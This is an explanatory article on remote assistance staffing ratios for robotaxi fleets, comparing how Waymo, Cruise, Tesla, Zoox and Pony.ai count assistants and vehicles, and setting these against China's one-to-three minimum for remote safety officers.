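# Remote assistance staffing ratios for robotaxi fleets

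## What remote assistants do and how a request is handled

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The vehicle's sensors, computers and software, together called an automated driving system, steer, brake and pick a path through traffic. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American fleet, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

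Automated driving systems still encounter situations they cannot handle alone, such as traffic cones in an odd pattern or a truck blocking a narrow street. The vehicle can then request remote assistance over the mobile network from a person in a control room, who may be in another state or country. This remote assistant answers a question about the situation or suggests a path, and the automated driving system continues to do the driving.

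Remote assistants cost money, and one assistant can help many vehicles in turn. The staffing ratio is the number of assistants on duty per vehicle. It is written as "one to 20" when each assistant serves 20 vehicles, and it falls as each assistant serves more. How far it can fall depends first on what the control room staff do, and companies and their critics use the same few words for different jobs.

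### Watching, advising and driving

The usual definitions come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes and refines them. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when its own system cannot manage a situation. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person elsewhere does some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating and gear changing in real time. In remote monitoring, a person observes data on the vehicle's position, surroundings and state of repair without influencing how it moves.

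How many vehicles one person can handle depends on the job. A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time, so the ratio is one to one during remote driving. Someone who monitors continuously may watch several vehicles, up to the number a person can follow at once. An assistant who only answers requests has no vehicle to handle between them, and this idle time lets a small staff cover a large fleet.

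Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle processes the human input, rather than by the equipment the operator uses. They divide the driving software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a path, and acting through the steering, throttle and brakes. Input that enters at the first or second stage is assistance, since the software still has to turn it into motion, while input that goes straight to the controls is driving. For example, a vehicle might stop for a dark patch on the road, perhaps only a shadow. An operator could turn a steering wheel to show whether to go around the patch or over it, and this would still be assistance if the software used the turn only to choose between those two options.

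Philip Koopman, an engineer and longtime critic of the industry's safety claims, disputes that remote assistance and driving are so clearly separate. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a single additional input can be enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo vehicle arguably drops to SAE Level 2, where a human must supervise the system, for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. Much of that dispute is about legal responsibility. For staffing, the label matters less than how long a vehicle needs a person's attention.

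Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an assistant tells a vehicle that an area is safe to enter although the vehicle's sensors have detected an object there. The vehicle may then disregard the object, and its collision avoidance becomes less reliable, so they argue that the assistant must watch until the manoeuvre is over. Such a request takes far more of the assistant's time than one that needs only a quick yes or no.

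### One request from start to finish

The fullest descriptions of the work come from seven companies' letters answering questions that Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent them in February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the answers from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Markey's office published it in the same file as replies from executives at Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro and May Mobility. The companies were describing themselves to a sceptical politician, and all seven withheld how often their vehicles send requests. An outside certification firm, TÜV SÜD, did audit Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, including whether the work met the definition of assistance.

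A request begins when the automated driving system meets something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones could be closing either of two lanes, and the vehicle asks which one is closed. Other requests are more routine, such as checking whether a passenger is still inside or whether the cabin is clean. Vehicles may also ask for confirmation. Waymo programs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a vehicle may still request a "confirmation check" before it crosses. The mix of requests also changes as the software improves. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. These are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the total fell.

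At Waymo, software then matches the request with an available assistant certified for that type of task. Each assistant's account gives access only to the tools for which that assistant has passed a test. Tesla's reply describes a similar queue, in which operators wait for the software to assign them a vehicle and cannot connect to one at will.

The assistant then has to make sense of an unfamiliar street. A Waymo assistant gets live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the vehicle has detected. They can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also gives its staff sound from the scene and a view of the vehicle's planned next move.

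The vehicle may be moving or stopped while a request is handled. Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that assistance can begin only once the vehicle has stopped, so a vehicle in difficulty may hold up traffic while it waits. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving. The claim is too broad for Waymo, whose vehicles send some requests even when they could confidently proceed, but it fits the harder cases better. Motional wrote that its interactions typically take place with the vehicle stationary or moving very slowly.

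The assistant can answer with a word or a route. In the cone example, the assistant indicates which lane is closed. In a more complicated scene, the assistant can tell the vehicle which lane to use, or can draw a path for it to consider. Motional's vehicles send a plan with the question, and the assistant approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded pick-up area.

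The automated driving system then checks the advice against what its sensors currently detect. In an example from Waymo's reply, a vehicle received a suggested path but waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the vehicle reversed to make room, the assistant proposed merging again, and the vehicle merged. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would refuse dangerous advice, although federal investigators have examined a case in which a Waymo vehicle followed a wrong answer.

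After that, the assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, whichever vehicle sends it. Handling time is the time an assistant spends on one request, and Waymo grades its assistants on both handling time and correctness. Waymo wrote that the time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" on average.

### When no answer comes

Waymo told Markey that its vehicles resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an assistant replies. For example, a van blocking the lane might pull away. The number of requests therefore overstates how often a human changes what a vehicle does. It may better reflect how busy assistants are, since an assistant who has started studying the video has spent that time even if the vehicle no longer needs an answer.

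If the question is not resolved, the vehicle can wait where it is or seek a minimal risk condition. This is a stopped state, ideally out of the traffic lane, that serves as a last resort when the vehicle cannot continue. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote that its vehicles can keep driving without contact until they find a suitable place to pull over. If Motional cannot help a vehicle remotely, the vehicle stays stopped and the company may send a crew.

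*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the replies, notes that the fallback of stopping when a request goes unanswered assumes a vehicle that needs advice can still find a safe place to stop without it. Often it can, but the stopped vehicle is still in someone's way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of robotaxis stopped in travel lanes, including complaints from San Francisco's transport agency about blocked buses and streetcars. Stopping lowers the chance of a collision but leaves other people to deal with the obstruction. An unanswered request is therefore usually a traffic problem first, and its seriousness depends on where the vehicle stops and who is trying to get past.

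### How the companies' designs differ

The replies describe broadly the same arrangement, with a few differences that matter for staffing. The table shows delays as one-way transmission times in milliseconds (ms). The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compiled them from the letters and later correspondence.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to trucks | No figure |
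| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge the vehicle a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | No figure |
| Waymo | Answer requests and suggest paths | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
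| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and give guidance on request | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo stressed that its assistants do not watch vehicles, singly or in groups, but wait for requests. Zoox wrote that its staff, whom it calls tacticians, monitor the robotaxis in the fleet but step in only when a vehicle sends a request. It is unclear how closely they watch, which matters because watching takes time that an assistant could give to other vehicles. Zoox also tracks how busy its tacticians are. If demand is high, it can bring in more of them, move work to another centre, or, unusually, reduce the number of robotaxis available to customers to fit the staff it has.

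Unlike the other companies, Tesla allows its remote operators to drive its vehicles. The operators can also unlock doors, restart systems, change the destination and nudge a vehicle forwards or backwards. When everything else has failed, they may take direct control if the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at no more than 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed vehicle at once, without waiting for a field worker or a first responder.

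Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) counts three crashes under remote control in Tesla's reports to the federal safety regulator. In July 2025 an operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that both crashes happened in Austin, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In May 2026 an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. In all three cases the car hit a fixed object while moving below the speed cap. The reports don't show how often remote driving leads to a collision, because they cover only crashes and Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators take over.

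Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a vehicle stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Waymo now has fewer occasions to use it because the company paused all its US freeway driving in November 2026 after a ban in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

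### Why delay matters less for advice

Waymo's figures of 150 and 250 ms are median times for information to travel one way between vehicle and assistant. They exclude the time it takes to find a free assistant and for that person to look, think and respond.

Such delays are serious for a remote driver. A car at 30 mph covers about 3.4 metres in 250 ms, so a driver whose video arrived that late would be seeing the view from 3.4 metres back. If the return path were equally slow, the car would travel another 3.4 metres before any correction reached the wheels. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

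Some delay in remote advice is acceptable because the vehicle brakes and swerves on its own while it waits, and checks the advice when it arrives. Hans and Walter, who otherwise favour remote driving, acknowledge that assistance needs less bandwidth and copes better with a weak network. Using a centre abroad instead of an American one also adds little delay. If an answer takes five seconds in all, the extra distance adds about a fifth of a second to the round trip.

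Markey's staff object that even a short delay could leave an assistant advising on a scene that has already changed. Zoox had already written that its vehicles would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with what is actually there. That safeguard depends on the vehicle's own perception, and a problem with that perception may have prompted the request. Still, a scene can change far more in the seconds an assistant spends thinking, or in the minutes a vehicle might spend in a queue, than in a quarter of a second of transmission. Of these delays, the wait for a free assistant is the one that grows when a company has too few assistants.

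### The Event Response Team and the other jobs

Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but only staff in the United States belong to its Event Response Team. This team consists of the most senior assistants and handles what the company calls complex, emergent tasks. After a collision, it talks to the police and the rider, arranges towing, and gathers the photographs and sensor logs that regulators require. Only this team can use the shoulder tool. A collision presumably occupies one of its members for much longer than the few seconds an ordinary request takes, and a free assistant in the Philippines cannot take over. A single figure for assistants on duty therefore doesn't show how many can handle a collision.

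Robotaxi fleets also rely on workers who are not remote assistants. Waymo's roadside crews retrieve vehicles that cannot resume driving. Depot workers clean the cars, a job described in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026). Rider support takes calls from passengers. Joel Ricks Johnson, who films his Waymo trips in Arizona, told ABC15 that he called rider support when cones in the lane kept his car from completing a right turn. His call went through a separate channel from any request the car itself made about the cones.

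Tesla's remote operators also speak to riders who ask for help, whereas Waymo has a separate department for that. A Tesla operator and a Waymo assistant would each count as one person in a staffing ratio, even though the Tesla operator may spend ten minutes reassuring a passenger.

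## Staffing reported by Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxi companies seldom publish staffing figures. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles. Totals that Waymo published in February 2026 work out to one assistant for every 43 vehicles. That is at least twice as many vehicles per assistant as Cruise reported, but most or all of the difference could come from how the two companies counted.

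### What the ratio counts

A staffing ratio compares workers with vehicles, and a company can count both in several ways. The broadest count of workers includes everyone who keeps the fleet running, such as cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews. A narrower count includes only remote assistants, either all those on the payroll or just those on duty at a given moment.

Companies employ many more remote assistants than they have on duty at any one time, because the vehicles run day and night and the staff work shifts. Interiano wrote that Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four shifts a week, for an average of 42 hours. A week has 168 hours, so Aurora needs four people to keep one desk occupied at all times, before allowing for holidays or sickness. With a 40-hour week, it would need 4.2. A company with one assistant on duty for every 40 vehicles therefore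 has roughly one on the payroll for every 10.

Even "on duty" is a little imprecise, because it can include people on breaks. Most assistants at May Mobility work from 9:45 am to 6 pm, but their active working time is 6 hours and 55 minutes excluding breaks, according to the company's reply to Markey. If ten people are on that shift, about eight are at their desks on average. Waymo's assistants can log out whenever they feel tired, and the software stops sending them requests until they return. A count of people logged in would therefore be lower than a count from the rota.

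Vehicles are just as hard to count, because a company may own cars that it has not yet put into service. Mario Herger, who writes about driverless cars, reported in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) that Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in operation in October 2026. The company also planned to have imported 5,100 vehicles of a single Chinese-built model by the end of the year. Counting all the cars bought would give a much larger fleet than counting only those in service.

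Vehicle counts also depend on the period they cover. Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated "for some amount of time" between noon and 11 p.m. on 20 December 2025 in the part of San Francisco that lost power that day. Vehicles came and went, so the number there at any one moment was probably smaller.

The number of remote assistants on the payroll is useful for estimating the wage bill. How long a stuck vehicle might wait for help depends instead on how many assistants are on duty and how many vehicles are on the road, since vehicles parked in a depot overnight rarely need assistance.

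### Cruise in 2023

Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after a serious collision in San Francisco. The New York Times then reported that the company had 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, and a "vast operations staff" of 1.5 workers per vehicle. Two people familiar with the operation told the newspaper that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Readers could easily take the staffing ratio to mean that each car had more than one remote assistant.

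Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded in a comment on Hacker News. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes him as writing that assistants were helping the cars 2 to 4% of the time on average, in complex urban environments. It also quotes Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo, who said the company had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

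Cruise's figure of one worker to 15 vehicles and the newspaper's figure of 1.5 workers to one vehicle differ by a factor of more than 20, but both can be right because they may count different groups of workers. For every 100 vehicles, the newspaper's figure gives 150 workers. Cruise's figure gives five to seven assistants on duty, which means 21 to 28 on the payroll if the control room was open at all hours. That leaves more than 120 people to clean, charge and repair the cars and do other fleet work. The newspaper's phrase "operations staff" fits this reading, but the next sentence in its story caused confusion by describing "the workers" as the ones intervening.

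The two accounts are closer on how often vehicles needed help. Testo said that a session, meaning one request for assistance, typically occurred every four to five miles, which is within the newspaper's range of 2.5 to 5 miles. Different definitions probably do not explain the newspaper's lower figure of 2.5 miles. Cruise was counting sessions, and Testo said that the cars often opened one before they were certain of needing help, so some sessions presumably ended without any human input. Interventions should therefore be rarer than sessions, but the newspaper's sources put them at the same rate or higher. Those sources may have been describing a harder area or a worse period.

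Cruise's two figures together give a rough average length for a remote assistance session. At an average of 15 mph, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover the four to five miles between sessions, and 2 to 4% of that is about 20 to 50 seconds. This average could reflect many quick confirmations and a few long rescues.

Vogt also said that Cruise deliberately overstaffed to handle local bursts of requests. The published numbers allow a partial check. An assistant who serves 15 vehicles, each needing help 2% of the time, is busy 30% of the time. With 20 vehicles at 4%, the assistant is busy 80% of the time. In the middle of the range, an assistant would be free about half the time and could handle a modest burst. Near the top, the assistant would have little spare time, so Vogt's description holds only if the true values were in the middle of the range or lower.

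If Vogt was right, Cruise chose its ratio of one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars to leave spare capacity, and could have operated with fewer assistants on an ordinary day. He wrote that assistance was already rare enough that reducing it much further would bring no "huge cost benefit".

### Waymo in February 2026

Waymo kept its remote assistance staffing numbers confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. That month, Waymo announced that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which works out to about one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

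Waymo did not publish that ratio. Its reply to Markey gave both totals but withheld "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential business information. The company may well plan its shifts with a different number, perhaps one for each city or type of request. Waymo's assistants only answer requests, but Understanding AI described the 70 as people who "oversee" the fleet, which suggests that each one watches 43 vehicles.

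The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including cars that are charging, being cleaned or idle. Waymo did not say how many are usually moving, but the number can be estimated from its mileage.

Waymo's vehicles were driving just over 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour if the driving was spread evenly. If moving vehicles averaged 25 mph, about 950 were moving on average, or 14 for each of the 70 assistants. At 15 mph, about 1,590 were moving, or 23 per assistant. The two estimates are roughly a third and a half of the fleet.

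The table applies several counting conventions to the same company in the same month. The payroll figure assumes a 40-hour week.

| Workers counted | Vehicles counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70 assistants on duty | 3,000 in the fleet | One to 43 |
| 70 assistants on duty | 950–1,590 moving (estimate) | One to 14–23 |
| About 290 assistants on the payroll (estimate) | 3,000 in the fleet | One to 10 |
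| 35 assistants on duty, if all those in the US belonged to the Event Response Team | 3,000 in the fleet | One to 86 |

The last row is an extreme case. Waymo includes the Event Response Team in its 70. It also wrote that about half its assistants, including the entire team, are in the United States. If the same split applies to the people on duty, the team could have anywhere from a handful of members to about 35 working at once, leaving between 35 and nearly 70 assistants for ordinary requests. The number available for ordinary requests is probably towards the upper end, since some assistants in the United States presumably do ordinary work and team members may help with it between emergencies.

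The estimate for moving vehicles also assumes an average speed of 15 to 25 mph, which suits city driving with stops at traffic lights. Freeway trips would raise the average, and at 30 mph each assistant would have only 11 moving vehicles. But the estimate leaves out vehicles that are in service but parked between trips, and these can also send requests, such as cabin checks.

A weekly average also understates the workload at busy times such as Friday evening, when people take far more taxis than at four in the morning. If the fleet covered twice its average mileage in the busiest hour and 70 assistants were still on duty, there would be 27 to 45 moving vehicles per assistant. Waymo wrote that it tracks requests by city and time of day to keep staffing adequate, so it probably has more assistants on duty at busy times. It gave only the figure of "approximately 70" at "any given time", so the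 size of any increase is unknown. Waymo's three example shifts overlap for an hour from 5 am, 1 pm and 9 pm, which adds staff at each changeover but not in the evening rush. Other staff work staggered hours that may cover the rush.

There is no Waymo equivalent of the New York Times figure for Cruise, which counted all operations staff. Waymo called its assistants "a relatively small portion" of the staff who support the fleet, who also include mechanics, electricians and security guards, but did not give a total. Counting all operations staff would show far more staff per vehicle than Waymo's ratio of one to 43, as it did for Cruise.

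### Whether requests grow more slowly than miles

Waymo argued in its reply that its need for assistants would not grow in proportion to its driving. It wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue and staffing to change accordingly.

Waymo could need more assistants even if its vehicles requested help less often per mile. If the fleet doubled its mileage while requests per mile fell by 30%, total requests would rise by 40%, so Waymo would need more assistants overall, though fewer per vehicle. The reduction per vehicle would be smaller if software improvements eliminated the easy requests first and left the slow, complicated ones to people.

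Waymo gave no numbers to support the claim. It can be partly tested with data that the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, collects from operators each quarter. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026), Ben Hubbard reports that Waymo recorded 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second, so the number of stops must also have grown by about 18%.

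The number of rides fell by 3% over the same period. Vehicles without a rider drove 47.9% of the miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard concludes that remote help scales with miles driven rather than rides given. A company that sends out more empty cars therefore gives its control room more work without earning more fares.

On this evidence, help grew in exact proportion to miles, contrary to what Waymo told Markey. But two quarters is a short period, and Waymo claimed an improvement over a longer one. Conditions also changed, since Waymo's cars began returning to freeways at the end of July after a pause of more than two months. Stops are also only one part of what assistants handle.

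Stops appear to be a small part of the assistants' work. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, Waymo's 4 million weekly miles in February would have produced about 19,600 stops a week, or 117 an hour. Shared among 70 assistants, that is one stop every 36 minutes each, and Waymo says that a typical interaction lasts seconds. The assistants probably also handle many requests from vehicles that keep moving or resolve the question themselves, which are not counted as stops. This calculation applies a California rate from the summer to the whole fleet in winter, but even a rate several times higher would leave the assistants mostly idle if they handled only stops.

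The California data are not comparable with Cruise's figure of one request every four to five miles. They show 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or one every 204 miles, which would suggest that Waymo's vehicles need help 40 or 50 times less often. But Cruise counted every session its cars opened, including those opened as a precaution, and Waymo has not published an equivalent count.

### Whether each assistant now serves more vehicles

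The staffing figures are hard to compare because Testo's phrase "driverless AVs" is ambiguous. If she meant all the vehicles in Cruise's driverless fleet, then Cruise's one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles compares with Waymo's one for every 43, and a Waymo assistant served two to three times as many vehicles. If she meant only the vehicles driving at the time, the comparable Waymo estimate is one for every 14 to 23, and the ratios hardly differ. The second reading seems slightly more natural for a company describing who is on shift, but her statement doesn't make clear which she meant.

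Waymo's total also doesn't show that its vehicles needed less help than Cruise's, though its software may well have been much better by then. If each moving Waymo vehicle had needed an assistant 2 to 4% of the time, as Cruise's did, assistants with 14 to 23 vehicles each would have been busy for roughly 27 to 91% of an average hour. Except near the top of that range, 70 people could have kept up.

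Other differences between the companies could affect the comparison in either direction. Cruise's figures describe a fleet of 400 cars, half of them in San Francisco, with spare staff for local surges in demand. Waymo ran 3,000 vehicles in six cities, and problems in different cities are less likely to coincide. Waymo's 70 also include specialists who may spend a long time on one collision, and Testo did not say whether Cruise counted such people as assistants.

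Comparing Waymo with itself over time would avoid most of these problems, but only half the data for this is available. Two recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was driving 6 million miles a week by 24 November, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting site. Both figures are about 50% higher than in February, so the average vehicle's weekly distance was about the same, around 1,330 miles.

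The number of assistants on duty in November is not known. If Waymo still had 70, the ratio had fallen to one assistant to 64 vehicles, with 20 to 34 moving vehicles for each assistant. If it had added staff in proportion to the fleet, it had about 105 on duty and the ratio was still one to 43. Waymo's claim about requests implies a number between 70 and 105, and the flat rate of stops in California suggests it was closer to 105.

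The difference will matter more as the fleet grows. Herger cites a report that Waymo aims to have around 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At one assistant per 43 vehicles, Waymo would need about 470 assistants on duty and nearly 2,000 on the payroll. At one per 64, it would need about 310 on duty and 1,300 on the payroll.

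## Staffing in China: the one-to-three rule and company claims

In November 2023, China's transport ministry set a minimum of one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. About eighteen months later, Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors that one of its remote assistants could serve as many as 20 vehicles. It then set a target of one to 30 for the end of 2025. It gave no ratio in its first three investor calls after that date.

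### What the guidelines require

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cover self-driving buses, coaches, lorries and taxis on public roads. Buses and coaches must carry a driver or safety officer, and lorries must do so "in principle". Only taxis may run without either, and they must count as fully autonomous, have the city government's approval and stay within a designated area. The operator must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles.

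The guidelines don't specify how to count officers or vehicles. The natural reading is that the ratio compares officers on duty with vehicles in service. A company with 300 taxis on the road would then need 100 officers on duty, and about 420 on the payroll to maintain that level around the clock.

Safety officers, whether in the vehicle or elsewhere, must know the traffic laws and the vehicles' routes, and must be able to take control in a critical situation. Their role is closer to that of a standby driver than that of an assistant who waits for requests. The ministry probably chose a number as low as three because someone who may have to take over needs to follow what the vehicles are doing.

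The ministry issued the guidelines for trial use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation in October 2025 and had not seen a final version by then. Local transport authorities may set stricter requirements than the ministry's, but the guidelines contain no provision for looser ones. A later national rule or a city's own permit conditions may still have lowered the minimum staffing level.

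### Pony.ai's ratio

Pony.ai operates in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. In the company's *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou put the ratio at one assistant to 20 vehicles, compared with one to three, the ministry's minimum, a year earlier.

Lou credited the software. The cars could now recognise a traffic police officer's gestures without help, and nobody had to confirm a passenger's status or inspect the cabin at each pick-up and drop-off. These changes would save time but may not account for the whole difference. For an assistant to go from three vehicles to 20 without getting busier, each vehicle must need 85% less of the assistant's time.

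More likely, assistants in early 2024 had little to do. If Pony.ai's cars needed help 2 to 4% of the time, as Cruise's did in 2023, an assistant with three cars was busy for 6 to 12% of a shift. The ministry's rule may well have set the 2024 ratio. If so, some of the later improvement came from using assistants' idle time.

James Peng, the chief executive, gave the same figure more loosely in the same call, citing a ratio of "up to 20" and saying that one assistant could "effectively monitor" 20 vehicles. "Up to" suggests a best case, perhaps a quiet hour or an easy district. Monitoring is also different from the job Lou described, in which assistants respond to requests with suggestions.

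In August 2025, during the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Peng said he was confident of reaching a ratio of one to 30 by the end of the year. In November, during the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Lou and the chief financial officer, Leo Wang, both told investors that the company was on track.

It is unclear whether Pony.ai met the target. In the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) in March, executives said that the company had beaten its 2025 fleet target and gave the number of daily orders per car in Shenzhen. On assistants, Lou mentioned only "improving remote assistant efficiency". The *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) in May contains no ratio either. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) in August, Lou said that the vehicle-to-staff ratio for the ground and remote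 teams had "improved significantly", again without a number. Executives had mentioned the ratio in three consecutive calls but gave no figure once the deadline had passed. This is only weak evidence that Pony.ai missed the target, because companies drop figures for many reasons.

In August, Xiaoyi Lei, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked how Pony.ai was becoming more efficient, giving remote assistance as one example. Lou gave one new number in reply, saying that the company needs only three people per 100 robotaxis for "daily operations".

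Three per 100, or one to 33, would slightly beat the old target if the three are remote assistants, but they may not be. Lou's example was the depot, where cars find a charger and park themselves, and he compared the three people with the 100 drivers who clean, charge and maintain 100 ordinary taxis. Pony.ai's own Chinese translation of the call, *2026 年第二季度财报会议实录* (2026), calls the three "运营人员", or operations staff, which doesn't settle whether remote assistants are among them.

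The number is also implausibly low if it covers everyone on the payroll. Pony.ai had about 2,000 robotaxis at the time, so it would have had 60 people to clean, charge, repair, rescue and advise them, with about 14 at work at any moment. Lou was probably counting people on shift, or only some of these jobs.

Pony.ai's figures may not be typical of China, because its competitor WeRide and Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, could staff their control rooms quite differently. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries by the end of July 2026, and Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), an article about Pony.ai's growth.

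### How the floor and the claims can coexist

The gap between the ministry's minimum and Pony.ai's claims grows with the fleet. The company had 270 robotaxis in 2024, more than 900 in November 2025 and 2,768 at the end of September 2026. The last figure is from its results announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The table shows how many people would be on duty under each ratio if every vehicle were in service in China. The real numbers would be smaller because some vehicles are abroad and others are parked at any given time.

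| Fleet | One to three | One to 20 | One to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 (2024) | 90 | 14 | 9 |
| 900 (November 2025) | 300 | 45 | 30 |
| 2,768 (September 2026) | 923 | 138 | 92 |

At one remote assistant per 30 vehicles, Pony.ai's November 2025 fleet would need a third as many assistants as the one-to-three minimum requires for its much smaller 2024 fleet. Pony.ai has disclosed its ratio to investors, so it probably doesn't think it is breaking the rules. It could be complying in several ways, though the evidence for each is indirect.

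The guidelines may not apply to Pony.ai's cars. They cover vehicles that have product approval from the industry ministry. Pony.ai's results announcement describes its April 2026 licence for Guangzhou and its service in Shanghai's Pudong district as "demonstration" operations, and a car on a demonstration licence may fall outside that definition. But the guidelines also call for operators to comply with the 2021 rules on road testing and demonstration, so the ministry seems to have had such cars in mind.

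The guidelines' categories also don't match how robotaxis operate in practice. China's national standard separates "highly" from "fully" automated vehicles, roughly Levels 4 and 5 on the SAE scale. Level 4 vehicles drive themselves only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area, while Level 5 vehicles can do so anywhere. The guidelines reserve remote officers for fully automated taxis and require a safety officer on board highly automated ones. Pony.ai calls its robotaxis Level 4, so the guidelines, read literally, would require a safety officer in every Pony.ai robotaxi, regardless of remote staffing. But Chinese cities have licensed the company to carry paying passengers with no staff on board, so local officials must be relying on other rules or on a looser reading of the guidelines.

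Those local permits could set their own staffing ratios. Wallstreetcn's *The Other Side of Pony AI's Commercialization Push* (2026) reports that Chinese cities have no large-scale system for recognising one another's approvals. A company has to progress in each new city from tests with a safety driver to a fully driverless service. Ratios might then differ between cities, and "up to 20" could be the most permissive one. This is an inference, since Pony.ai's executives did not tie the figure to any city. But it seems the most likely main explanation, because it would also account for the empty driver's seats.

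Alternatively, the company may have been describing what its technology could do rather than how it staffed its shifts. Lou said that "current technology allows" one to 20, and Peng said that an assistant "will be capable of" monitoring 30. Both statements could be true even if the company kept one officer for every three cars to satisfy a regulator. However, Peng presented the ratio as a reduction in operating costs, and in August 2025 he listed remote assistance among the costs that had already fallen. The technology would reduce those costs only if the company used it to change staffing, so at least some of the change had probably reached actual shifts.

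The ministry and the company may also be counting different workers. The officers in the ministry's rule must be able to take control of the vehicle. Lou told investors in November 2025 that Pony.ai's assistants never control the car through the steering wheel or pedals. In May 2026 he described this as a safety measure, saying that an assistant who cannot control the car cannot cause an accident through a wrong input or a network delay.

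Pony.ai could in principle employ a few assistants to answer requests and a larger group of safety officers to meet the rule, and tell investors only about the assistants. This is speculation, since the executives mentioned remote assistants and ground crews but no second remote team. Alternatively, regulators might accept an instruction to pull over as a form of control. The ministry's guidelines leave some room for this. They require vehicles to record remote control commands "if any", so the ministry did not assume that every vehicle would receive them.

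### The ratio as a measure of progress

Investors have reason to ask about the ratio. While cars still had safety drivers, companies could report how far a car travelled between human interventions. Wang told Wallstreetcn in March 2026 that this measure becomes irrelevant once nobody is in the car to intervene, and that people should look at fleet size and the remote assistance ratio instead. Pony.ai gave no ratio on its earnings call that month. Huxiu lists a fall in support staff among the factors that will decide whether Pony.ai can keep its lead over WeRide and Apollo Go.

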